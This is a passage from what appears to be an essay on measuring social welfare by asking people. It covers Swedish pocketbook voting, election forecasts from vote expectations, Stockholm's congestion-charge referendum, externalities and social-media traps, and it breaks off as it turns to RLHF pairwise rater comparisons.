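Even if these effects are real, they should barely distort a national verdict. Shark attacks affect few places, and every football game has a loser as well as a winner. Recessions are a more serious problem, and we can learn little about how voters judge them from studies of sharks and football.

Sweden's 2010 election seems to offer better evidence, because it followed a worldwide recession. Healy and colleagues found that changes in income during the recession affected votes less than the gains from an earlier tax cut did. They infer that voters credited the government with the tax cut but did not blame it for the recession.

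The inference is plausible but goes further than the method allows. The researchers compared Swedes who lost more income with Swedes who lost less. If the recession made everyone slightly less willing to support the government, the comparison would not show it. Detecting that would require comparing many elections, including some that followed recessions the government had not caused.

### The weight given to the election year

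A vote at the end of a four-year term should reflect all four years. Many researchers think voters mainly remember the last one or two. If so, a government could neglect people for most of its term and still win by raising their incomes just before the election.

Gabriel Lenz and Andrew Healy found this bias in an American experiment in which people judged governments from graphs of income growth. Healy and colleagues replicated the finding with 1,958 Swedes. Each graph showed four years of growth in average income, and participants rated how good the economy had been over the whole term. An extra percentage point of growth raised the rating by 0.10 if it came in the first year, 0.26 in the second, 0.34 in the third and 0.51 in the fourth.

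With those weights, a government that raised incomes by 3 percent in its first year and then kept them steady would get 0.30 from growth, while one that raised them by 1 percent in its last year would get 0.51. Yet the first government would have given people an extra 3 percent in each of four years, or 12 percent of a year's income in total, and the second only 1 percent.

The tax records showed the opposite pattern. In the whole sample, after the researchers allowed for age, education and similar differences, a 10 percent rise in household income increased the probability of voting for the government by about:

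| When income rose | Increase in support |
|---|---|
| First year | 1.9 points |
| Second year | 1.0 points |
| Third year | 1.0 points |
| Fourth year | 0.6 points |

Healy and colleagues attribute the large effect of the first year to the government's main tax cut, which took effect then. Another possible explanation is that people voted on their total income over the term. A lasting pay rise in the first year benefits someone for four years, while one in the last year benefits them for only one, so these voters would weight the four yearly changes in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. The Swedish weights are fairly close to this, at roughly 3.4 : 1.8 : 1.8 : 1.

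Either explanation supports treating the result as a verdict on the whole term. But this was a single election after an unusual first year. Also controlling for how people had voted in 2006 roughly halved the estimated effect of the first year. In the whole sample, that effect was then no longer clearly different from the effects of the second and third years.

The contrast with the experiment suggests that people may remember their own finances better than they judge a graph of the nation's. Voters in the experiment had no bills or savings, so the page was the only record of an early gain. In real life, someone who has had a higher income for four years may still feel the benefit on election day, even if they have forgotten when it began.

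### Whose gains the result counts

People who don't vote add nothing to the total. If they have little at stake, their abstention helps the better option. But turnout often also depends on income, age and education, which can distort the result.

Suppose half of a population is rich and half is poor. The government's policies raise each rich person's income by £50 a month and reduce each poor person's by £60, so the average change is a loss of £5. If 80 percent of the rich and 50 percent of the poor vote, the average change among voters is

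(0.8 × 50 − 0.5 × 60) / (0.8 + 0.5) = a gain of about £8.

Pocketbook voting would then favour a government that made the population poorer on average. Higher turnout reduces the error but does not always remove it. If 90 percent of the rich and 75 percent of the poor voted, the gains and losses among voters would cancel, and the result would still not reflect the population's average loss. Turnout in Sweden has been above 80 percent since 1960, so its elections are less exposed to this problem than those of countries where many poor people do not vote.

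Even people who vote may not respond equally to their own gains. Christensen and colleagues cite research on 15 democracies in which voters as a whole responded more to income growth among the rich than among the poor. Equal turnout alone would not correct that imbalance.

### From a change in income to welfare

If everyone voted, remembered the whole term and allowed for recessions, the result could show whether the government had raised average income, but average income is still not welfare. Suppose a reform costs each of 40 poor people £100 a month and gives each of 60 richer people £80. Total income rises by £800 a month. If a pound is worth twice as much to the poor people, welfare falls, because their £4,000 loss is equivalent to an £8,000 loss for the richer people, who gain only £4,800.

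Voters may partly correct for this themselves. If people respond to the percentage change in their income, £100 matters more to someone who earns £1,000 a month than to someone who earns £4,000. The Swedish analysis measured income changes as percentages but did not test whether these fit votes better than absolute amounts.

Income also leaves out much of what people care about. One person may lose £500 a month by choosing to work part-time, while another loses the same amount because they can't find full-time work. Their tax records would look the same, although the first person may be happier than before. Answers to the survey question about a person's "economic situation" might distinguish the two, but they would not capture a better school or a longer wait for surgery.

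Voters also need to compare the government with its opponents. If incomes fall by 2 percent under a government but would have fallen by 4 percent under its opponents, a voter who asks only "am I better off than before?" will punish the better government. The Swedish parents partly avoided this mistake because they responded to what the parties promised to do next. But their votes depended on predictions about their own lives, and people often misjudge how much a change will affect them.

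Finally, very different average gains in welfare can produce the same vote share. In the earlier model, a government wins 52.3 percent if the average gain is 9.1 and people's other feelings about it range from −200 to 200. It wins the same share if the average gain is 91 and those feelings range from −2,000 to 2,000, or if nobody gains anything but its leader is slightly more likeable. To work out the average gain from the result, a researcher would have to know how strongly people felt about everything else.

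## What forecasting shows about questions on oneself and questions on others

Estimates of social welfare can't be checked against a true figure the way election forecasts can be checked against the vote. Pollsters forecast elections mainly by asking people either whom they will vote for (the intention question) or who they think will win (the expectation question). Neither question is about welfare, but comparing them shows whether pollsters learn more when people describe themselves or when they describe everyone.

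Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, used American surveys from 1952 to 2008 that asked the same people whom they intended to vote for and who they expected to win their state, usually about a month before a presidential election. The surveys covered 345 state races, with an average of only 38 respondents in each. The majority answer to the intention question matched the state's winner in 239 races, or 69 percent. The majority answer to the expectation question matched the winner in 279, or 81 percent. The two majority answers differed in 76 races, and the expectation answer was right in about three quarters of those.

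Expectations also predicted the margin more accurately than intentions did. After adjustment for small samples and typical biases, forecasts of a candidate's vote share were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points when based on expectations and 5.6 points when based on intentions. The best weighted average of the two forecasts gave expectations 90 percent of the weight.

### Polling people who have polled their friends

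Rothschild and Wolfers explain the difference with a simple model. Each respondent has in effect polled m voters, including themselves, and names whichever candidate is ahead in that group. Suppose a candidate has a share v of the whole electorate. In a close race, the candidate's share of a random group of m voters varies around v with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). The share of respondents who expect the candidate to win is therefore about

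Φ(2√m × (v − ½)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. The larger the groups, the more strongly expectations respond to a small lead. The survey answers fit the formula best when m is about 11.

With that value, about 63 percent of people should expect a candidate with 55 percent of the vote to win. A small sample is much less likely to put the wrong candidate ahead when the true split is 63–37 than when it is 55–45. The table shows the model's results for random samples of different sizes.

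| Respondents | Chance that intentions pick the winner | Chance that expectations pick the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 79% |
| 38 | 73% | 95% |
| 100 | 84% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

A pollster would need to ask about 270 people how they intend to vote to match the accuracy of asking 38 people who they expect to win, so each expectation is worth about seven intentions. The figure is seven rather than eleven because respondents name only the likely winner, not how far ahead that candidate is among their friends. In a sample of 1,000, expectations lose this advantage because intentions are already accurate enough.

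Rothschild and Wolfers' better-known figure is that people answer as if they had polled twenty friends. Friends tend to vote alike, so they are less informative than the same number of random voters. They estimated that slightly less than half of the variation in votes is common to a social circle, and concluded that twenty friends are about as informative as eleven random voters. This conversion seems too generous. If friends' votes were that strongly correlated, even a huge circle would be only about as informative as two random voters, by the earlier formula for correlated errors. People must therefore be allowing for their friends' leanings or learning from other sources as well. The figure of eleven is more reliable because it measures how informative the answers are, wherever people got their information.

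The model also explains why expectations can be useful when the sample is unrepresentative. If a pollster interviews only Democrats, the intention question is useless because they all give the same answer, but their expectations also reflect their friends, who include some Republicans. Under the model, about 63 percent of Democrats in a tied race will expect their own candidate to win, because they count themselves. If the Democrat has 60 percent of the vote, the share rises to 83 percent. A pollster who knows how far Democrats usually lean toward their own candidate can subtract that bias and estimate the result.

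Rothschild and Wolfers tried this with the real surveys. Forecasts based only on Democratic voters' expectations missed the vote share by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 for forecasts based on the intentions of the full sample, which was twice as large. Forecasts based on Republican voters' expectations were slightly more accurate. But the correction has to come from past elections, and the model does not account for all of the partisan lean. Democrats were typically about 40 points more likely than Republicans to expect a Democratic victory, whereas the model predicts a gap of 15 to 25 points in a close race. Wishful thinking probably explains some of the difference.

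### The record in other elections

Expectations have often done better in large polls too. Rothschild and Wolfers collected 338 polls from several countries, most with about 1,000 respondents, that pollsters had conducted within 90 days of an election. Expectations picked the winner in 83 percent of them and intentions in 76 percent. Sampling error is small in polls of this size, so the gap more likely comes from shared error in the intention polls, as when one party's supporters are less willing to answer. But in polls taken more than 180 days before an election, expectations were right only 48 percent of the time and intentions 63 percent. The researchers were unsure why, but perhaps few people know how their friends will vote so far in advance.

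British elections show a similar advantage for expectations, with one bad failure. In *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck fitted forecasting models to earlier elections and tested them on the eight from 1987 to 2017, using polls from up to four years before each. The model using expectations identified the party that would win the most seats in 80 percent of months, while the same model using intentions did so in 73 percent. The average error in seat shares was 3.9 points with expectations and 4.9 with intentions. But before Labour's victory in 1997, the expectation model was right in only 15 percent of months, compared with 62 percent for the intention model. The polls had been badly wrong in 1992, when the Conservatives won, so many people may have refused to believe that Labour was ahead.

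The forecaster Andreas Graefe compared expectations with other methods over the last 100 days before seven American presidential elections, from 1988 to 2012. According to PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations*, their errors in predicting vote shares were 51 percent smaller than those of ordinary polls and 6 percent smaller than those of prediction markets, where people bet on the result. Graefe used past elections to convert expectations into votes. In the current version of the formula,

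incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote = 41.4 + 15.9 × share of people who expect it to win.

*A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for* (Jackson, 2024) describes a survey from about a month before the 2024 presidential election in which 55 percent of respondents expected Kamala Harris to win and 42 percent expected Donald Trump to. Since 1956, every presidential candidate whom more than half of respondents expected to win had won, but this time Trump won. Graefe's formula converts the survey answers into 50.4 percent of the two-party vote for Harris, who received 49.2 percent according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. The error was only 1.2 points, but the race was so close that this was enough to predict the wrong winner.

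Asking people about their home state did not help. *Your 'Citizen Forecast' calls the presidential race for* (NPR Illinois, 2024) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans in which the home-state answers gave Harris 305 electoral votes and Trump 233. The actual result was 226 to 312. Mongrain and Stegmaier's *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts* points out that intention polls had also underestimated Trump. People who followed the polls would therefore have made the same mistake in many states at once. Expectations were more accurate for Congress, where Republicans won both chambers. In Civiqs' *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly* (2024), more voters expected Republicans than Democrats to win the Senate, by 46 to 29 percent, and the House, by 44 to 36 percent.

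A third kind of question asks only about people whom respondents know. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, asked Americans what percentage of their friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances would vote for each candidate in 2016. People in the same poll gave Hillary Clinton an average 53 percent chance of winning and Trump 43 percent, possibly because the media had forecast a comfortable Clinton victory. But forecasts based on their reports about their social circles correctly gave Trump a majority of the electoral votes. They also predicted the right winner in 77 percent of states, compared with 61 percent for forecasts based on respondents' own intentions. The social-circle question predicted the national gap between Clinton and Trump less accurately than the intention question did. In France in 2017, it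 did better on every measure the researchers used.

Galesic's team has found that the social-circle question predicted results better than voters' own intentions in eight elections, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025). In Austria in 2024, its average error per party was 1.9 points, compared with 3 for intentions. In both Austria and the United States that year, people's estimates of the whole electorate's vote shares were slightly more accurate still. However, USC Dornsife's *Can these questions continue to make political polls more accurate?* reports that a 2020 forecast combining the social-circle question with a question about who would win each respondent's state wrongly predicted a narrow Electoral College victory for Trump.

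### When people describe the whole country

People can be much gloomier about their country than about themselves. Every year, the Federal Reserve asks US adults about their own finances and about the local and national economies. In October 2025, 73 percent said they were at least doing okay financially, but only 26 percent rated the national economy as good or excellent. The table compares selected years from the survey, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)*.

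| Answer | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own finances: doing okay or living comfortably | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Local economy: good or excellent | 63% | 38% | 45% |
| National economy: good or excellent | 50% | 18% | 26% |
| Better off than a year ago | 32% | 19% | 23% |
| Worse off than a year ago | 14% | 35% | 28% |

The percentages in the first three rows are not directly comparable, because "doing okay" is a lower standard than "good". Someone whose own finances are okay may reasonably call the economy "fair". The changes over time are better evidence. Between 2019 and 2025, satisfaction with personal finances fell by 2 points, while approval of the local economy fell by 18 and of the national economy by 24.

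This pessimism partly agrees with what people say about themselves. In 2019, far more people said they had become better off over the past year than worse off, but by 2025 the balance had reversed. If people judge an economy by its direction, their opinions of the country should have worsened too, so the gap between personal and national answers is not simply a measure of error. An official who looked only at the first row would miss the reversal in personal answers.

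Questions about happiness give a cleaner comparison, because researchers can ask people to estimate what others report about themselves. In a 2016 survey of 40 countries by the polling company Ipsos, people guessed on average that fewer than half of their compatriots would call themselves happy. In surveys that asked people about themselves, more than four fifths said they were happy. Some respondents may have exaggerated their happiness to an interviewer, but exaggeration would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

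News coverage is one likely cause. People know their own bank balance, see some of the local economy when they shop or look for work, and learn about the national economy mostly from the news. They rate their own finances highest, the local economy lower and the national economy lowest. Because the news covers layoffs and price rises but not households that pay their bills as usual, even accurate reports can leave readers with too bleak a picture. The Federal Reserve's figures fit this explanation but do not test it, and people may also be right that their town is doing better than the country.

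Partisanship is another cause, as the Swedish tax-record study found. But government and opposition supporters lean in opposite directions, so much of this bias should cancel in a national average. Loyalty to one party can't by itself explain why fewer than three in ten Americans approved of the national economy both under Trump, in 2020 and 2025, and under Joe Biden, in 2022.

### First-hand knowledge and common sources

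The evidence indicates that asking respondents about others rather than themselves helps when they observe those others directly, because their answers then cover people the pollster never interviewed. It does harm when the answers rest on the same secondhand source, because respondents then share that source's errors.

Suppose each of n respondents observes m random voters, including themselves, and reports the percentage who support a candidate. If a news story makes every report wrong by c, the expected squared error of the average is c² + s²/(nm), where s is the standard deviation of individual votes. The intention question has an expected squared error of s²/n. Asking about others is therefore more accurate if

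c² < (s²/n) × (1 − 1/m).

In a close race, s is about 50 points. If m is 11, the question about others becomes less accurate than the question about intentions once its shared error exceeds 7.7 points in a poll of 38 people, or 1.5 points in a poll of 1,000. These thresholds are higher if the intention poll has a shared error of its own, such as missing one candidate's supporters.

Disagreement between respondents can help show whether they had the same information. If everyone in a state relied on one newspaper, nearly all would name the same likely winner, even in a close race. Rothschild and Wolfers found that respondents disagreed widely in close races, and estimated that very little of the variation in expectations came from information shared across the state. This check is useful but imperfect, because wishful thinking also makes people disagree. Near-unanimity about the state of the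 country is weak evidence if everyone has read the same reports.

People get secondhand information from friends as well as from the news. *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Palermo, Loreto and Cimini, 2026) models a population in which people learn about one another through their friends. In one example, the population is split evenly between two groups, but members of one group have about twice as many friends within their own group as members of the other. If people report only on their own friends, their average estimate of the better-connected group's share of the population is about 54 percent. If they also pass on what their friends have told them until their estimates settle, the average rises to about 65 percent. This happens even though nobody in the model reasons badly or lies, because the better-connected group is overrepresented each time information passes from one friend to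 another. Averaging everyone's estimates does not correct the error.

Even people who know each other may observe less than they think. *Socializing social sampling models* compared students' beliefs about their acquaintances' behaviour with what those acquaintances reported. The typical correlation was 0.13, and the beliefs were wrong by 10 to 11 percentage points on average. People can therefore describe their friends usefully only when they can see the behaviour or their friends talk about it, as many do about how they will vote.

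### Why a vote is easier to estimate than welfare

The successful forecasts predict how many people will choose each option, not how much each person stands to gain or lose. Expecting an option to win is therefore different from judging that it serves the common good. Someone could predict the exact result of the housing referendum without knowing which outcome would be better for the city.

Other people's welfare is also harder to observe than their votes. A renter can easily tell a friend "I'm voting yes", but the friend may never learn how frightened the renter is of losing their home. If the renter has misjudged their own welfare, a friend who relies on their account will repeat the mistake.

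Some market research comes closer to measuring amounts. In conjoint analysis, researchers infer how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between versions. *Predicted preference conjoint analysis* asked respondents to predict their peers' choices instead of making their own, and this improved the estimates in four online experiments. A city could use the same method to ask tenants how much extra rent their neighbours would pay to avoid moving. The answers would still depend partly on the neighbours' incomes.

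Forecasters can also use past election results to correct their estimates. Graefe used them to convert expectations into vote shares, and Rothschild and Wolfers used them to correct for a sample made up entirely of Democrats. A planner who suspects that residents are too gloomy about their neighbours can't calculate a similar correction, because there is no record of a city's true total welfare.

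## Effects on people who are not asked or cannot feel them

In the housing referendum, everyone affected by the measure has so far lived in the city and had a vote. Suppose the new buildings would also bring traffic to a neighbouring town, making each of its 2,000 residents worse off by 0.5. The town would lose 1,000 in total, so the measure's true effect would be 910 − 1,000 = −90. If the city asks only its own residents, the total will favour the wrong option even if every answer is exactly right.

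Economists call an effect of a choice on people other than the one who makes it an externality. If a share q of the affected people go unasked, the average answer overstates the true average by

q × (average effect on those asked − average effect on those left out).

Interviewing more city residents doesn't reduce this error. A random sample of everyone affected would remove it, apart from chance variation, because the people sampled would fare about as well on average as those left out.

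Some of those affected can't answer a survey, such as young children, animals and people who haven't been born yet. Respondents may also feel an effect without connecting it to the choice. If exhaust fumes gave each of 100,000 people an extra one-in-10,000 chance of a heart attack this year, about ten more of them would have one. None could tell that traffic was the cause, so all 100,000 could honestly leave out the added risk when asked how traffic affects them.

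Truthful bidding does not prevent externalities, as *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with advertising. Suppose three advertisers value a slot at 10, 8 and 3. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by lying about what the slot is worth to them. If the winner sells a sham medicine that does 50 worth of harm to the public, the auction lowers welfare by 40. A more harmful product could lower welfare by any amount, even if every bid is truthful.

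### Who had a vote in Stockholm

In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a congestion charge. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around the inner city, up to €6 a day, with no charge at night or at weekends. The mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls, but the Green party demanded the trial in return for supporting the national government. In a city referendum that September, about 53 percent voted to keep the charge.

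Many of the people who crossed the ring had no vote in the city's referendum. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson 2014), about 318,000 people worked inside the ring, and more than two thirds of them commuted from outside it. Some of these commuters lived elsewhere in the city, and others lived in surrounding municipalities. Fourteen of those municipalities held their own referendums, in which about 60 percent of voters opposed the charge. In the city, 53 percent voted for the charge, but when all these votes are combined, about 52.5 percent were against it. Berndt Rasmussen uses the case to illustrate a "gerrymandered majority", which depends on an arbitrary choice of who belongs to the group.

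But the combined total is also a poor measure of the region's opinion. Eliasson (2014) points out in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that outside the city, only municipalities with centre-right majorities voted, and polls there had already found most people opposed. Their referendum was also "somewhat different", according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. In Eliasson's surveys, support was consistently about 3 percentage points higher in the city than in the whole county. If that gap held in September, a county-wide vote would have been close to a tie.

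The suburban votes also don't show that the charge was bad for the suburbs. Eliasson notes that people living inside the ring paid much more on average than people outside it and saved less time, because the worst queues were into the city in the morning and out of it in the afternoon. Based on tolls and travel times alone, suburban residents had more reason to vote yes than inner-city residents did. They may have misjudged their own interests, objected to the broken promise, or cared about something else, such as where the money would go. A minority of suburban commuters may also have paid every day and gained little, which the averages would not show.

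Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use people's stakes to decide who belongs in the group as well as how many votes each person gets. They would give some power over a decision to everyone with something to gain or lose from it, and none to anyone else. A town can therefore settle matters that affect only the town, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think problems with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government.

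Drawing the boundary too widely can change the result if votes are equal, but not if they are weighted, because unaffected people then get no votes. If Stockholm had included every resident of the county, someone who never went near the inner city would have had as much influence as someone who drove through it twice a day. The Swedish government drew the widest boundary when it justified making the final decision itself on the grounds that the charge affected the entire nation.

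### Opinion before and after the trial

Eliasson compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge. The percentages leave out undecided people.

| Survey | Area | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | County | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | County | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | County | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge became permanent | City | 65% |
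| 2010 | City | 67% |
| 2011 | Urban core of the county | 68% |

People's support for the charge changed much more than their beliefs about it, so having underestimated its benefits does not seem to fully explain the shift. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22 percent and congestion by 30 to 50 percent, but the share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006, and by 2011 it was roughly back to its 2004 level. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, support rose from 15 to 53 percent.

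Many drivers didn't notice how much their own behaviour had changed. Their answers implied that they had cut their trips across the ring by 5 to 10 percent, while counts showed that private car trips had fallen by about 30 percent. A planner who relied on drivers to say how the charge had changed their travel would therefore have missed about three quarters of the reduction.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could explain some of the rise in support. Suppose a driver would pay 2 a day to save time worth 1.5, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Before the charge starts, the payment feels like a loss of 4 and the time saved like a gain of 1.5, so the driver votes no. After it starts, abolishing it would save 2 but lose time worth 1.5, which feels like a loss of 3, so the driver votes to keep it. The charge still leaves the driver 0.5 a day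 worse off, if welfare depends on the actual gains and losses rather than on how strongly the driver feels them.

*The Swedish Congestion Charges* suggests that people also judge a new charge against a price of zero until they get used to paying. Eliasson prefers an explanation that depends less on individual gains and losses: people judge an unfamiliar policy by whatever familiar issue it reminds them of. During the political fight, many associated the charge with taxes or hostility to drivers. Later, politicians of all parties accepted it and earmarked the revenue for a new bypass, and it became an ordinary part of traffic management. The share of newspaper articles that were positive also rose, from 3 to 42 percent, after the trial began.

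Opinion also became more favourable elsewhere. *The road to acceptance* (2016) surveyed 4,738 people in Gothenburg twice before a similar tax began and once afterwards, and found that they became more positive about it. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) found that attitudes in Stockholm were similar to those in two comparison cities before the charge, but that support in Stockholm was later much higher, even after allowing for other differences.

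In Stockholm, 66 percent of people opposed the congestion charge in 2005, and 68 percent supported it in 2011. Answers based on experience are usually better evidence than predictions, but some of this change came from people getting used to the charge or seeing it differently. Neither figure proves whether the charge made most people better or worse off.

### When everyone answers correctly about the wrong change

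Drivers can know exactly what a trip is worth to them and still create a traffic jam, because each one treats the other cars as given. The same problem can arise with a product that people feel they have to use because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this problem among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

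Suppose a student values life at 0 if nobody uses the app, −10 if everyone uses it, and −60 if everyone except the student uses it. The student would correctly ask for 50 to be the only one to leave, but would also correctly pay 10 for everyone to leave. An economist who looked only at the first amount would conclude that the app makes the student better off by 50.

Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) their utility from not using it. The price at which they would stop using it while others continue measures u(1, X) − u(0, X). The value of the product's existence to them is u(1, X) − u(0, 0). The two are equal only if people who don't use the product are unaffected by those who do.

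The researchers asked students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks, and used a series of choices to narrow each price to within $20. If a computer drew an offer above a selected student's price, the student would get the full offer for deactivating, so students had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then described a mass deactivation at the student's university. They first asked how much the student would need to be paid to deactivate if all the other participants had also been asked to. They then asked how much it would be worth to the student to have all participants deactivate together. For this last question, they promised to pay the others just enough to compensate them for deactivating, so that students would consider only their own gain or loss.

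| Four-week change | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The sample included 371 students who used TikTok. Their answers about leaving alone, added up, suggest that they would lose about $20,400 if they all left, but their answers about leaving together suggest that they would gain about $8,900. The first total has the wrong sign even if nobody misjudged their own life, because each student put a dollar value on leaving while everyone else stayed.

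People who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more for others to leave, $65 on average for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Including them raises the average to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. But non-users made up almost half of the TikTok sample, compared with about a third of the students who began the survey. Weighting the two groups by their shares when the survey began would lower the TikTok figure to about $38, still well above zero.

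The result for Instagram is less clear. Only 46 percent of its users would pay for everyone to leave, and the median user would want about $10 to accept everyone leaving, so the negative average comes from a minority with strong feelings. Among TikTok users, 60 percent would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Some may have wanted everyone to take a month's break rather than leave permanently.

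The samples were also self-selected. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of those who took part preferred a world without the app, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. Weighted by the size of each group, the overall figure is about 47 percent. To test whether their questions made people negative about any technology, the researchers asked another group about map apps. Students valued those positively even when everyone would have to give them up.

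Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using an app they wished did not exist. It came up in 76 percent of these users' answers about Instagram and 40 percent about TikTok. But a voluntary agreement to quit might not last. Users still wanted almost $40 to leave when others had been asked to leave too, so many would be tempted to return once their friends had gone.

### Asking everyone whom a choice affects

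The simplest remedy is to extend the survey to everyone affected, or to a random sample of them. This works well when a few people have a lot at stake, but less well when many people each have a little. In the neighbouring town, each resident would lose 0.5 from the extra traffic. If each answer is wrong by about 2, independently of the others, an estimate of the town's total loss from a sample of 100 will typically be off by 400. Even asking all 2,000 residents would leave a typical error of about 89, almost as large as the overall loss of 90 the survey is meant to detect.

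The people affected can also be hard to find. Those who would move into the new flats may live anywhere, and many don't yet know they will move. Parker and colleagues add that the number of transactions that might affect any one person is practically unlimited, so asking people to report on all of them would heavily burden those harmed. Letting them bid against harmful advertisements would also favour people with money. They often can't judge whether a message deserves their attention until they have given it.

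### Trustees for those who cannot answer

A young child can't say what a housing law is worth to them, but a trustee can answer on their behalf. Because the trustee judges only the child's good, the answer can go into the sum as if the child had given it. James Mill distrusted representatives because they have interests of their own, and a parent who owns a house may well confuse its value with the child's welfare. Giving a vote to an adult who lacks one avoids this problem, but a baby couldn't use a vote.

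Having many trustees is safer than having one because their errors can partly cancel. If 10,000 parents each misjudge their own child's interests by 2 units in random directions, the total is typically off by about 200. If one official answers for all 10,000 children and is wrong by 2 units per child, the total is off by 20,000. Parents may share errors too, but an official's error affects every child.

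Trustees for future people face a further problem, because even when they agree about what will happen, their answers depend on how much weight they give to later lives. Suppose neglecting a dam would raise the welfare of each of a town's 100 residents by 3 today, but lower the welfare of each of 100 residents by 10 when the dam fails in 40 years. The total gain is 300 and the later loss is 1,000. A trustee who counts future welfare equally will oppose the neglect. One who discounts it by 3 percent a year will value the loss at 307 and narrowly oppose the neglect, while one who discounts it by 4 percent will value the loss at 208 and accept the neglect.

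A choice may also affect how many people will exist. Suppose the new flats lead to the birth of 20 people whose lives are each worth 5. If the original 100 residents average 10, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, but the average falls to about 9.2. A trustee can estimate how good the new lives would be, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the city should aim for the highest total or the highest average.

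A trustee for animals has to rely on behaviour and biology. An animal's choices can show which of two conditions it prefers, and how hard it works for something can show how strongly it wants that thing relative to others. Neither kind of evidence puts the animal's gains on the same scale as a person's, so the trustee also has to choose a conversion rate. An error in that rate gives every animal in the sum too much or too little weight.

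### Asking about whole outcomes

A survey can avoid the social media trap by asking "How would your life go if everyone left?" instead of "What would you need in order to leave?" The answer is still a self-regarding judgment, but it is about the change a policy would make.

These questions are harder to answer because people have to imagine a situation they haven't experienced and believe that it could happen. Bursztyn and colleagues said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. Participants in the Instagram and map surveys put the chance at about 45 percent. The researchers concede that their wording may have come close to deception, but saw no other practical way to give the question real consequences.

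The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly. If regulators could keep or remove each of ten apps, there would be 1,024 combinations, and the value of removing one would depend on which others remained.

A full-scale trial, like that of Stockholm's congestion charge, lets people experience the outcome before they judge it. But voters there experienced the charge together with better public transport. According to Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Congestion Charging in Stockholm* (2020), planners had expanded bus services and added new subway cars before the trial began. A trial is also possible only if the city can reverse the change, as it can with a toll but not with the demolition of renters' homes.

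Eliasson raises a different worry, that officials could impose an unpopular policy and count on approval afterwards if people tend to accept whatever they get used to. Comparing opinions before and after a trial helps reveal such a change, but doesn't settle which opinion should count.

### Measuring outside effects and adding them

A planner can instead measure externalities separately and add them to the total of people's own answers:

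social welfare = reported effects on those asked + measured effects that their answers leave out.

Measuring effects directly is the most practical way to include those that nobody notices. Traffic counts in Stockholm recorded the trips that drivers didn't realise they had given up, and medical data could reveal the extra heart attacks from exhaust fumes. But if residents have already allowed for cleaner air in their answers, adding a separate figure for their health would overstate the gain by counting it twice.

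The measurements also have to be in the same unit as the answers. Stockholm's evaluation produced almost 30 reports on traffic, emissions, safety and other effects, but people still disagreed about whether the charge was worth it. *The Stockholm Toll* estimated that the charge's costs exceeded its benefits by more than 1 billion Swedish kronor a year, including 580 million for extra public transport. Such a result depends on how the analyst prices an hour in traffic or a tonne of exhaust. The costs may also fall on another group without a vote. Harvard Graduate School of Design notes that the city used funding from higher levels of government to limit its own spending on the trial.

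A planner who has measured an externality can change people's choices by charging for it. Parker and colleagues propose auditing advertisers and penalising them for the harm they cause. If the seller of the sham medicine had to pay 50 for winning, the slot would be worth 10 − 50 = −40 to them. The seller would stay out of the auction, and the advertiser with a value of 8 would win. The auctioneer could instead audit one winner in ten and charge ten times the harm, as long as advertisers could afford the penalty. The model assumes that an audit reveals the true harm, which is a strong assumption for harms such as political misinformation. Parker and colleagues estimate that auditing political advertisements on one large platform could be worth $1 million to $10 million a month, but warn that the figure is too rough to use as a forecast.

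In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) explain why a tax on social media is harder to set. When a student leaves TikTok, people who don't use it feel less left out, but friends who stay have one fewer person to talk to. A tax high enough to make everyone quit would raise average welfare in their sample, but it would also take TikTok away from the 40 percent of users who were unwilling to pay to have it removed.

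## What pairwise comparisons from AI raters reveal about average welfare

Developers of AI language models often show people, called raters, two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. The developers then train models on the pooled choices, even when raters disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes average utility across users as the target of this training. To see whether comparisons can identify that average, we first assume that the answers affect only the raters, who honestly choose what is better for themselves.

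Developers do not always ask for self-regarding judgments. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences". They selected raters using 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off, so the raters' choices are partly evidence of what the researchers preferred.

### How training pools preferences

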